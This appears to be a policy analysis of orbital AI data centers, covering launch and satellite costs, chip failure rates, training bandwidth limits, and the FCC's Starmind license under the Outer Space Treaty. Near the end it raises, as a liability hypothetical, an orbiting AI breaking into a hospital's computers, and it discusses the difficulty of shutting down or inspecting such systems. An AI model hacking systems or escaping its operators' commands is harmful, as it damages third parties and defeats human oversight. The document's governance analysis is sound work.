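The saving from moving to orbit comes from electricity. Forethought calculates the cost of supplying 1 kilowatt without interruption for five years. On the ground, solar panels at a very sunny site average about a third of their rated output, so supplying 1 kilowatt takes 3.5 kilowatts of panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather. Together these cost $5,590, including fuel.

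A panel in a dawn-dusk orbit works about 95% of the time. But cheap silicon cells of the kind Starlink uses lose about 8% of their output each year in orbit. After five years 66% remains, so the operator has to launch half as much panel again to have enough power at the end. The panels for 1 kilowatt then cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. If launch costs L dollars per kilogram, orbit and ground cost the same when

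1,198 + 17.56 L = 5,590

which gives L = $250. With the lightest panels that Forethought thinks possible, the threshold rises to about $570. It is nearly $1,100 against a ground site that uses no gas, because such a site needs 80 hours of batteries.

This calculation favors orbit because it spreads the full cost of the ground power plant over only five years. Panels and turbines on the ground last much longer than that, while a satellite's panels burn up with it. If the cost of the ground plant is spread evenly over 20 years, the threshold falls from $250 to $18, or to about $60 with 7% interest on both orbital and ground costs. Replacing worn-out batteries would raise these figures somewhat. The totals in the table spread ground costs over 20 years, so orbit costs more than every ground option at $250 and needs roughly $100 to match ground costs. The $250 threshold applies only to a developer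 who cannot get a grid connection and has no use for the power plant once the chips are obsolete.

### The cost of dead chips

The assumption that 9% of chips fail each year comes from Meta's data, which recorded 419 failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Counting all 419 would give a rate of 17% a year, so the 9% includes only about half of them. Some of the others were software or network faults, which don't damage chips. At 9% a year, 38% of the chips have failed after five years, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all orbital hardware except the chips. It adds nothing for the chips because an operator on the ground has to buy replacements too.

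At that failure rate the penalty is harsher than it needs to be, since most of the dead chips worked for a few years first. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, measures how much work a fleet delivers over its whole life. If satellites fail at a rate λ per year and the mission lasts T years, the cost of each unit of work rises by a factor of

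λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Over five years, this is 1.27 at a 10% failure rate and 1.58 at 20%. At Forethought's rate it is about 1.25 instead of 1.38, which would lower the cost in the $100 scenario by $0.8 billion.

Chips failing more often in orbit than on the ground would be a worse problem. If 20% failed each year in orbit and 9% on the ground, the operator in orbit would lose 67% of its chips in five years by Forethought's method. It would have to spend $7.6 billion more on chips than its competitor on the ground, and about $2 billion more on satellites to carry them. The $100 scenario would then cost about $45 billion, more than any of the ground options. Google's proton-beam test caused no permanent chip failures, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet run data-center chips in orbit at full power for several years.

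Chips also become obsolete. Turyshev calculates that if the best chips improve by 20% a year and 10% of satellites fail, each unit of useful work costs 1.93 times as much as it would on a satellite that neither failed nor aged. Most of the increase from aging also applies on the ground, where chips become obsolete just as fast. But only an operator on the ground can choose when to replace them, installing new chips after three years if they are much better or running the old ones for seven if they are not, and keeping the building and power supply either way. A satellite's owner discards the panels and radiators along with the chips. Varma, in *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow*, treats chip progress as the main issue, because the faster chips improve, the stronger the case for replacing a satellite launched last year.

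### How many times a Starship has to fly

The model's launch costs depend on how often SpaceX can reuse both stages of Starship. Forethought assumes a complete rocket costs $90 million to build, about $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the upper stage, Ship.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95M | 200 | $475 |
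| 10 | 1 | $41M | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14M | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6M | 150 | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8M | 150 | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9M | 150 | $19 |

In the third row, for example, each flight uses up $6 million of booster and $3 million of Ship, and operations cost another $5 million. Dividing $14 million by 150 tonnes gives $93 per kilogram. The payload is smaller in the later rows because a Ship that returns has to carry fuel for landing. Propellant and ground operations keep the cost from falling below about $13 per kilogram, however often the rocket flies.

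Orbital data centers therefore cost about as much as ground ones if each vehicle flies ten times, and clearly less if each flies 25 times. One Falcon 9 booster has flown more than 30 times, so 25 is a reasonable target for Starship's booster. It is a doubtful one for Ship, the upper stage, because SpaceX has not yet flown one twice.

The payload matters as much as the number of flights. If it stayed at roughly 50 tonnes, as on Starship's first two orbital flights, ten flights per vehicle would bring the cost to $280 per kilogram instead of $93, and SpaceX would need about 50 flights per vehicle to reach $100.

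These figures are also SpaceX's own costs, not the prices other companies pay. Estimates of today's figure vary widely, partly because some use costs and others use prices. Forethought uses about $1,500 per kilogram. Varma uses $2,700 and Turyshev about $3,400, both based on Falcon 9's prices, while the consultancy Bain puts Falcon 9's launch cost at about $600. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years once Starship is fully reusable, so it would have little reason to sell launches at cost to Google or Starcloud. SpaceX could be launching its own satellites for $100 per kilogram years before anyone else pays that little.

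### Mass per kilowatt

The cost of launching a data center depends on its mass as well as the price per kilogram. In one of Forethought's scenarios, Starship launches 4 gigawatts in 1,095 flights. At 150 tonnes per flight, that is 164,250 tonnes, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt. Launching 1 gigawatt would then cost $62 billion at today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, which is more than twice the price of the chips. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost $4 billion.

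At Elon Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a gigawatt would cost $15 billion at today's price and $1 billion at $100.

The launch price matters most at first. Cutting it to $100 saves $58 billion per gigawatt for the heavier satellite and $14 billion for the lighter one. Reducing the satellite's mass to Musk's figure saves $47 billion at today's launch price but only about $3 billion at $100. That $3 billion is still more than the $1.8 billion by which orbit is cheaper than the ground in the middle scenario, so mass could determine which is cheaper even after launch prices fall.

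Most independent mass estimates are much closer to Forethought's than to Musk's. Bain expects a gigawatt to take about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of 23 tonnes each, or 23 kilograms per kilowatt. Varma calculates 30 in the best orbit and 41 in an ordinary one, excluding the shielding and special packaging the servers would need. Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*, gives a range of 21 to 78, with a reference design at 41. Turyshev gets 34 to 59, including about 17 for the panels and 12.5 for the radiators. That radiator figure is several times Forethought's.

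One inequality shows what these masses imply. Orbit matches the cheapest ground option if launch and satellite construction together, multiplied by mass and by Forethought's 1.38 for dead chips, cost no more than $11,200 per kilowatt. If L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B the cost of building one (without the chips) and m the mass per kilowatt, then

(L + B) × m ≤ 11,200 / 1.38 ≈ 8,100

The last column of the table gives the highest L + B that meets this condition.

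| Estimate | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launching 1 GW at $1,500/kg | Launching 1 GW at $100/kg | Highest L + B that matches the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10 | $15B | $1.0B | $810/kg |
| Starcloud-3, as planned | 15 | $23B | $1.5B | $540/kg |
| Bain | 23 | $35B | $2.3B | $350/kg |
| Varma | 30–41 | $45–62B | $3.0–4.1B | $200–270/kg |
| Forethought, Harper | 41 | $62B | $4.1B | $200/kg |
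| Turyshev | 34–59 | $51–89B | $3.4–5.9B | $140–240/kg |

Forethought's panel masses make Musk's figure look too low. Its lightest panels weigh 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt, which leaves less than 2 for everything else. Adding its lightest radiators and Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy brings the total to 14.5, not counting the satellite's body, thrusters or lasers. Without spare panels to make up for aging, the total would be about 12. Starcloud-3's 15 is about the least that known designs allow, and it leaves almost nothing for the rest of the satellite.

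van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, nevertheless takes Musk's ratio as given. At $200 per kilogram it puts the launch of a gigawatt at $2 billion, which van Berkel calls modest. The same paper lists SpaceX's latest internet satellite, Starlink V3, at 2,000 kilograms and 100 kilowatts of solar power, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt with no AI chips on board. That alone would double the bill. Forethought credits the same satellite with only about 50 kilowatts, which would double it again.

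### Can a satellite cost $66 per kilogram?

The model's most fragile assumption may be the price of building the satellites. In the $100 scenario, everything except the chips costs $9.4 billion, or $6.8 billion before the 38% added for dead chips. Launch, at 41 kilograms per kilowatt, accounts for $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion. That leaves about $2.7 billion to build 41,000 tonnes of satellites, or $66 per kilogram. A family car costs roughly $20 per kilogram. The $66 is close to Forethought's estimate for solar panels, $1,198 for 17.56 kilograms, but satellites also contain thrusters, lasers, pumps and flight computers, which usually cost much more per kilogram than panels.

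In the same study, Forethought puts the cost of replacing a present-day satellite in the low millions of dollars. A million dollars for a two-tonne satellite would be $500 per kilogram. At that price the $100 scenario would cost about $60 billion, and even free launch would not make orbit competitive unless the satellites also became much lighter. SpaceX has the best chance of bringing this cost down, because it already mass-produces satellites and would build these by the thousand. But construction costs have to fall along with launch costs, and Starship's progress provides no evidence about construction costs.

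Turyshev includes the cost of construction explicitly and finds that, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. This limit is higher than the $200 in the table because Turyshev compares orbit with the full price of building a facility on the ground, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, although such a facility would outlast several generations of satellites. Including the ground facility's electricity bill would raise the limit, while accounting for failures, ground links and operating costs would lower it.

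Google hopes launch prices will fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, the level at which its researchers expect orbital data centers to become comparable in cost with those on the ground. Harper argues that $200 is only the price at which launch costs alone no longer rule out orbit. Launching the reference design would still cost $8.3 billion per gigawatt, three-quarters of the cheapest ground site's costs excluding chips. If satellites cost $66 per kilogram to build, they would have to weigh less than about 30 kilograms per kilowatt for orbit to match the ground at that launch price.

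### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of what orbit costs today seem to vary widely. Bain puts a 100-megawatt constellation at about 50% more per kilowatt than a comparable ground facility. The consultancy BCG (2026) says orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) covers four independent models, whose estimates run from about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed SpaceX's license, but that range matches the consultancies' estimates.

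Launch price and satellite mass account for most of the spread between the estimates. At today's $1,500 per kilogram and 41 kilograms per kilowatt, Forethought's method gives a total of $114 billion, or 3.1 times the cheapest ground option, which is close to BCG's figure. With Bain's $600 and 23 kilograms, the ratio is about 1.3. Bain also assumes that satellite hardware is now far more expensive than an equivalent building, which would account for the rest of its 50% premium.

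*Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports Turyshev's later conclusion that orbit would still cost 19–29% more than the ground if launch fell to $100 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that orbit would be 5% cheaper at that launch price. Mass accounts for part of the difference. At 59 kilograms per kilowatt, the top of Turyshev's range, Forethought's method makes orbit 6% more expensive than the ground.

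Repair would not make orbital data centers economical, even if robots could do it. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) designs a cluster that robots maintain by swapping out 5-kilowatt cartridges of chips. They would carry out about 400 operations per megawatt each year, more than 80% of them scheduled replacements of aging parts. A gigawatt would need over a thousand operations a day. The robots, spares and connectors raise the mass to between 50 and 75 kilograms per kilowatt. The cluster would need 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of new cargo per megawatt each year, compared with 8.2 tonnes for replacing Forethought's satellites every five years, so repair might save little or no launch mass. Tomaswick reports that swapping only the computers would cut cargo by 43% compared with discarding the whole spacecraft, but would cut the cost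 of computing by only 10%, because most of the money goes on chips and memory.

The price of electricity on the ground matters too. In Turyshev's analysis, orbit breaks even at about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial customers pay about 8 cents in Texas and 21 in California. For companies that cannot get a grid connection, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts power from on-site gas at 14 cents for a site with 500,000 GPUs and 21 cents for a site of another size, which rises to 27 cents if gas is very expensive. Most off-grid sites would therefore still be cheaper than orbit, but by much less than sites on the Texas grid.

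A company might pay more for orbit if its data center could start running sooner there. The same study puts GPU rental at $2.40 an hour. A gigawatt runs roughly 780,000 H100s, which would earn about $16 billion a year if customers rented all of them around the clock. A one-year delay could therefore cost more in lost revenue than the cheapest ground site spends in five years on everything except chips. This is the best economic argument for orbit, but it works only if launching a data center is faster than building one on the ground. xAI built its Memphis data center in only 122 days, and no company can yet buy enough launches to put a large data center in orbit.

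### Slow links make training expensive

Every comparison so far assumes that chips in orbit do the same work as chips on the ground, which is far from true for training. Van Berkel compares training a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 racks in a ground data center with training one on 8,000 satellites of similar power, about a gigawatt in each case.

The machines have to average their results after every step, so the key measure is how much data can pass between the two halves of the network. Suppose the satellites form a cube with 20 along each edge. A cut through the middle crosses 400 links between neighboring satellites and another 400 that connect opposite faces of the cube. At 100 gigabits per second each, the speed of today's Starlink lasers, these 800 links carry 10 terabytes per second, compared with 28,800 for the ground network.

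Each training step processes about a million tokens, at 6 operations per parameter per token, and exchanges about 12 bytes per parameter, which works out to 500,000 operations for every byte exchanged. At 10 terabytes per second, the satellites can therefore do at most 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, while the ground data center manages about 2 × 10²¹. The satellites would be 400 times slower, and their chips would sit idle almost all the time. Since the chips make up most of the cost, van Berkel concludes that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, but calls this a rough indication.

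The result depends heavily on the laser links. The 10-terabit links that Google wants would be 100 times faster, and by the same calculation training would run at a quarter of its speed on the ground. It would then cost about four times as much instead of hundreds of times, which is still far too expensive for a business with a 5% margin. Sharing results between satellites less often would help more. If the satellites exchanged data once every ten steps, links of that speed would no longer be the bottleneck. Google's researchers cite methods of this kind, whereas van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging at every step and considers even ten years optimistic for competitive training in orbit. They disagree about whether such methods can train the largest models as well as the usual methods do, which nobody has shown.

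Inference does much better, and van Berkel expects its cost to be competitive when the model fits on one satellite. But data centers on the ground can use fast networks to run inference more efficiently. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes how operators often use some servers to process prompts and others to generate answers, so that they can add more of whichever kind is the bottleneck. A satellite on its own can divide the work only among its own chips, and any loss of efficiency reduces an already thin margin.

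Sending answers down to Earth is a smaller obstacle than some critics suggest. Tomaswick expects limited bandwidth to keep orbital data centers from answering users' requests anytime soon. But Turyshev calculates that a 1-megawatt satellite with one 200-gigabit link to the ground could exchange 14.8 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour its chips use. At a few joules per token, a kilowatt-hour produces about a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes of text, which is thousands of times less than the link could carry. Video would come much closer to the limit.

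### When orbit could matter

Forethought thinks orbital data centers could match ground-based ones on cost between 2029 and 2031, three to five years after its study, if Starship's development stays on track. It uses two scenarios to mark the range it considers plausible.

In the slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030. By 2031 SpaceX has 18 rockets that each fly every six days, which makes 1,095 flights a year and puts about 4 gigawatts in orbit. In the fast scenario, Starship reaches rapid reuse in 2027 and SpaceX has 48 rockets by early 2028. They make more than 10,000 flights that year, and by the end of 2030 up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit, as much as forecasters expect data centers on the ground to add by then.

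Even the slow scenario needs more than six times as many flights in a year as Falcon 9 made in 2025, and more than seven times the 145 Starship launches a year that US regulators have approved. At 150 tonnes per flight and 41 kilograms per kilowatt, 145 flights would launch about half a gigawatt a year. The fast scenario needs around 27,000 flights in three years, along with $2.6 trillion worth of chips. Forethought expects chip production to become the limit before launch does. In that case, moving to orbit would change where chips run but add few to the world's total.

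Other forecasts are mostly later. Bain expects orbital data centers to start scaling in the early 2030s and to gain a cost advantage by the mid-2030s. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put cost parity in the late 2030s, though they think some uses could be viable sooner. BCG thinks data centers in orbit could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years but are unlikely ever to compete on cost. Musk was far more optimistic in early 2026, predicting that within five years companies would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year. But SpaceX's securities filing, which van Berkel quotes, says that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

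The evidence since May is mixed. Starship released its first Starlink V3 satellites in September, so the first step of the fast scenario happened on time. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is reportedly about two-thirds lighter than the same rack on the ground, a larger reduction than the 54% in Forethought's cheapest scenario. But Starship still flies only about once every eight weeks, and the fast scenario requires dozens of flights a day on some days of 2028. Canales still puts the launch limit at about 145 a year across three sites, and concludes that Starmind will become a pilot fleet at most.

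Forethought's judgment that orbit won't hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 therefore looks safe. Data centers on the ground may add 100 gigawatts by then. Putting a tenth of that in orbit would mean launching 410,000 tonnes, which would take about 2,700 flights, or 19 years at the present limit on launches. Even at Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take more than four years. The early 2030s are much harder to predict. Putting a few gigawatts in orbit by 2032 would require regulators to approve many more launches and SpaceX to reuse Ships routinely, both of which could happen. For orbit to take a large share of new construction, satellites would also have to cost a fraction of what they do now, and the evidence for that is weaker.

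The first Starmind satellite, which Musk expects to launch in late 2027, could settle some of this. SpaceX would know the satellite's actual mass per kilowatt before launch and could measure the GPU failure rate after about a year in orbit. Of the 72 GPUs on board, six or seven would fail in a year at a 9% annual rate and about fourteen at a 20% rate, so even one satellite could show which rate is closer, if SpaceX publishes the count.

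## The first licence and the Outer Space Treaty: which governments have authority

SpaceX needs the US government's permission to fly the first Starmind satellite, which Musk expects to launch in late 2027. It received much of that permission on November 25, 2026, when the FCC authorized it to operate up to a million data center satellites. This was the first constellation of orbital data centers the FCC had approved, so the terms are the best evidence of what a government now asks of a company that wants to run AI in orbit.

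### What the license allows

The order, DA 26-1273, is a conditional grant. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 25, 2033, 10% of the constellation by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deadlines altogether. The FCC instead set later deadlines than its ordinary rule, which would have required half the satellites by 2032 and all of them by 2035. The new dates follow the schedule that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, applies to large constellations.

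The FCC sets deadlines so that companies don't reserve frequencies they never use. These deadlines set a minimum pace and would not stop SpaceX from launching faster. The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

The limits on where the satellites may fly matter more. SpaceX applied for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers, and the FCC allowed six bands between 500 and 1,002. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the four bands above 600 kilometers need further approval, because SpaceX still has to give the FCC a plan for what happens to the satellites there once they stop working. SpaceX's March layout put 998,240 satellites in four layers, all above 600 kilometers. If the company keeps that layout, nearly the whole constellation depends on a debris plan that the FCC has yet to accept. The FCC also postponed its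 decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

Lasers would carry nearly all the traffic, and SpaceX told the FCC that normally no satellites would be transmitting by radio. The licence lets SpaceX use two radio bands, 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for signals down and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals up, but only for backup and emergency commands. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that SpaceX must coordinate with the other operators in those bands and cannot claim protection from their interference. If its transmissions cause documented interference, SpaceX must stop them immediately. It must also send the FCC reports twice a year.

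Regulators often set such terms for low-priority users of a frequency, but here the terms affect control of the satellites. SpaceX would use the radio to reach a satellite whose laser link had failed. If another operator's signal drowned out its commands, SpaceX would have no right to complain. If SpaceX's radio interfered with another operator, SpaceX would have to switch it off, even if it had no other way to reach the satellite. SpaceX warned the FCC that extra restrictions on these frequencies could cause it to lose satellites.

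The FCC decided the Starmind application in under ten months, faster than lawyers had predicted. In March 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *Bringing Order to Orbit* (National Law Review) that it expected such applications to take at least a year. It also noted that the FCC usually approves complex systems in stages, as in 2022, when the agency approved 7,500 of the roughly 30,000 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had requested. For Starmind, the FCC authorized the full million satellites, although the debris condition works as a kind of stage. The prefix "DA" in the order's number means that FCC staff issued it under delegated authority, without a vote of the commissioners.

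### What the FCC left out

Amazon, Viasat and WISPA, a trade association of wireless internet providers, objected to the application. The Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society raised concerns about collisions, re-entering satellites and the night sky. On re-entry and the night sky, the FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction.

The astronomers, who called themselves "disheartened and dismayed", argue that the FCC should weigh such effects because no other licensing agency can. They are right that there is no other agency, but that does not by itself give the FCC the power. The FCC's position is also not entirely consistent, because it has regulated orbital debris for two decades and debris is not a radio matter either. According to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), the leaders of the House Science Committee,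 from both parties, have criticized the FCC's plans to modernize its space rules as overstepping its authority over space safety. So the FCC is under pressure to do less outside radio, and Congress has not told any other agency to take on that work.

Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the license, Pultarova reported on December 7 in *Pollution and collision risks* (2026). Because FCC staff issued the order, opponents must ask the commissioners to review it before they can go to court. The International Dark-Sky Association challenged an earlier Starlink license because the FCC had done no environmental review, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the license in an opinion by Rao (2024). Since then the FCC has voted to exempt satellite licensing from environmental review, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from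 NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). Opponents could argue that the 2024 case concerned far fewer satellites and that the exemption is unlawful, but a court would take many months to resolve either argument.

The order seems to contain nothing about the AI. The conditions that Smith and CircleID describe concern radio, orbits, debris, deadlines and reporting. None of them deals with which models run on the satellites, who may use them or how anyone would shut them down. The only duty to stop anything applies to radio transmissions that cause interference, and a satellite could comply while its chips kept computing.

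This is unsurprising, because SpaceX applied to a communications regulator for permission to use radio. The agency that licenses antennas for a data center on the ground doesn't ask about its models either. But the town, the state and the utility also have powers over that data center, while the FCC's license is the main permission that an orbiting satellite itself needs.

The other federal check comes at launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rockets and reviews what they carry, and it can block a payload that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. The FAA could ask how an operator would stop the chips, but its rules do not require it to ask.

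### The other applicants

The FCC has three more large applications to decide. Shi and Christensen, who work for the Secure World Foundation, list them along with SpaceX's:

| Applicant | Satellites | Altitude requested | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km | Approved with conditions, up to 1,002 km |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km | Pending |
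| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | Pending |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | Pending |

Even the smallest of these would have more satellites than are active in orbit today. The three pending applicants resemble SpaceX in the ways that matter to a regulator. They would send data mainly by laser through communications constellations, and Blue Origin would use its own planned network, TeraWave. They generally ask for waivers and quick decisions, and they hope to start launching as early as 2027.

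The FCC's process is poorly suited to systems that rely on lasers, because international coordination covers radio frequencies but not lasers. A satellite with no radio might not need a frequency license, so the FCC's authority over these constellations rests largely on their backup radios. NASA told the FCC that Starcloud's lasers could interrupt other spacecraft's observations and blind the star trackers those spacecraft use to orient themselves.

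The Secure World Foundation had recommended partial grants, no waivers and a separate inquiry into very large constellations. SpaceX received much more than those recommendations would have allowed. Greenberg Traurig expects the first decisions to become a model for later ones, so Blue Origin and Starcloud can reasonably hope for similar terms, which would also not address AI.

### What the Outer Space Treaty provides

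The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty, allows an American agency to license satellites that will fly over most of the world's countries. More than 110 countries belong to the treaty, including the United States and China. Article I makes space free for every country to use, and five other articles determine who has authority over an orbital data center.

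Under Article II, no country can claim any part of space as its territory, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. An aircraft 10 kilometers above Brazil is in Brazil and under Brazilian law, but a satellite 700 kilometers above Brazil is not. Countries have accepted satellites overhead since 1957, and when a group of equatorial countries claimed the orbit above them in 1976, the space powers ignored the claim. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026), an article for lawyers who advise companies on orbital computing, is therefore wrong to describe a satellite in low orbit as passing through every jurisdiction on Earth every 90 to 120 minutes, with China and Russia applying their laws as it goes by.

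The Space Review's essay on the Global South uses the same article to make a better argument. It argues that if no country may appropriate orbit by using it, a few companies should not be able to fill the best orbits without asking anyone else. But SpaceX doesn't claim to own its orbits, and Article I protects its freedom to use them. No international court has ruled on whether the number of satellites alone can amount to appropriation.

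Article VI makes a state responsible for what its private companies do in space, and their activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. A government therefore cannot license a constellation and then stop supervising it. But the treaty does not define supervision, and each government decides how much is enough. For Starmind, the twice-yearly reports are the most visible part of this supervision.

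The United States licenses radio use, launches and imaging of the Earth from space, but it has no licensing system for newer activities such as computing in orbit. In March 2026 the Office of Space Commerce proposed a certification process for these activities, but it would be voluntary, and Congress has not given any agency the power to require it. A voluntary process is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty, which says that the activities of non-governmental entities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

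Under Article VIII, the state that has a satellite on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space, and the satellite's ownership does not change. If SpaceX's satellites are on the American registry, American law applies to them, and no other country may legally board, seize or command them without US consent.

Under Article VII, any state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site is liable for the harm the object does to other countries. A follow-up treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, defines harm as death, injury or damage to property. That covers a satellite that falls on a house or hits another satellite. It is doubtful whether it covers an AI that runs on a satellite and breaks into a hospital's computers in another country, because the satellite would not have touched anything. If it does not, the victim's government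 would have to rely on the general responsibility in Article VI, which has no procedure for compensation.

Other countries can raise concerns under Article IX, which requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests and lets a state request consultation if it expects harmful interference with its activities. Canada may have reason to do so, because the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). But Article IX gives Canada only the right to be heard, and the United States could hear its concerns without changing anything.

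### Does orbital AI sit in a legal vacuum?

*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary by Vishal Sharma, states the opposite view most strongly. Sharma, an advocate of AI governance, calls orbital servers "Legal Ghost Ships", permanently offshore and beyond any subpoena or democratic audit. He argues that a court cannot seize a server in orbit, and that the treaty does not require the launching state to enforce other countries' privacy laws. He thinks companies that put AI in orbit would in effect escape every state's laws.

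The treaty does not fit this description well. Sharma says Article VI keeps a satellite under the supervision of its launching state, but this merges three separate rules. Article VI requires a state to supervise its own companies, Article VII makes launching states pay for damage, and Article VIII gives control to the state of registry. For Starmind, the United States is the state concerned under all three articles. The satellites would therefore be under the exclusive authority of one government, not ownerless.

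The subpoena argument also fails, at least for American companies. Courts regularly order companies to act on machines that the courts cannot physically reach, because they have authority over the companies themselves. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud providers to hand over data in response to a valid warrant, wherever they store it. SpaceX has its headquarters, staff, rockets, ground stations, bank accounts and most of its executives in the United States. Even Leicht, who worries more than most about orbital compute, accepts that American law would still bind American companies.

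During the recent conflict between Iran and the United States, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the US government, according to an essay in The Space Review. The essay treats this as a warning to countries that depend on American satellites. It is equally good evidence that Washington can influence what private satellites do without physically intervening, at least when their owners prefer to cooperate.

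Data law is less clear, but the uncertainty is narrower than the critics suggest. The National Law Review article raises the question of which privacy law applies when an American company processes Europeans' data in orbit. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers companies established in the EU wherever they process data, and foreign companies that offer services to people there. Regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. These rules apply whatever the server's altitude. Lawyers have not settled whether sending data to orbit counts as exporting it to another country, which would require extra safeguards.

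In their commentary *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, LaRivee and Petit (2026) also ask who owns the new information that an AI in orbit derives from other people's data. They fear that space could become "a tax haven for data". But ownership of what an AI produces is also unsettled on the ground, and moving the chips to orbit adds little to the problem.

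The claim of a legal vacuum is strongest on inspection. A regulator can walk into a data center in Virginia and check that a machine is off, but nobody can do that in orbit, and the treaty gives other governments no substitute. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits by other countries, but it does not cover satellites. Article XI asks governments to share information about their space activities only as far as is "feasible and practicable". China has no legal right to check what runs on Starmind, and the United States has no legal right to check a Chinese constellation.

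The US government could inspect Starmind satellites in the factory, since it has authority over both the company and the hardware. After launch, it would have to rely on the data the satellites send back. An article in National Law Review proposes certification before launch and remote attestation, in which a chip uses a cryptographic key to prove what software it is running. Sharma proposes a similar measure under international law, with tamper-proof monitoring software built into the hardware. Both proposals are sensible, and both would have to be in place before launch.

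The same article overstates how hard it is for operators to update or override orbital systems after deployment. ADA Space uploaded the Qwen3 model to satellites already in orbit, and an operator with a working link can change almost anything except the hardware. Whether a government has the right to give an order is a separate question from whether it could enforce that order if the operator refused or the satellites stopped responding to the operator's commands.

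Sharma's other remedy is for the UN to designate some orbits as "International Data Commons", on the model of the high seas. The comparison undermines his proposal, because although the high seas belong to no one, every ship on them sails under some country's flag and obeys that country's law, much as satellites already do under Article VIII. The weakness of that system is that shipowners can choose which country's flag to fly.

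### Registering in a permissive country

Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, though most of their owners live elsewhere. A company that found American rules too strict might similarly register its satellites in another country. Nothing in the Outer Space Treaty requires a registry state to be strict, and an AI operator would need only one government willing to register its satellites under looser rules.

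Registering a satellite with a small, cooperative country would be harder than registering a ship there. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, a satellite belongs on the registry of a launching state, which means a country that launched it, arranged the launch or provided the site. The small country would have to be a launching state, which would make it liable for damage under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. For a constellation of thousands of satellites, that is a considerable risk to accept for a registration fee.

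US law also applies to American companies abroad. A US company needs an FAA license to launch a rocket from anywhere in the world, so Rocket Lab gets one for its launches from New Zealand. A foreign operator that booked a launch on Starship would go through the FAA's payload review, and if its satellites carried Nvidia chips, it would also have to comply with US export rules.

Licensing is weakest when a satellite launches on a foreign rocket. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused to authorize them. The FCC later made Swarm pay $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. The penalty worked because Swarm was an American company that wanted future licenses, and it would not have worked on an operator with no business in the United States.

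For now, registering elsewhere is only a small loophole for large AI systems, because only SpaceX has a rocket that could put gigawatts of chips in orbit. The loophole would grow if another country developed a heavy reusable rocket and sold launches to anyone. Leicht expects space companies to shop for favorable terms, partly to get away from the US government. He names Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democracies well placed to launch into sun-synchronous orbits. These countries are unlikely to become havens for reckless operators. Leicht sees the competition as partly healthy, since it would give more than one government a say.

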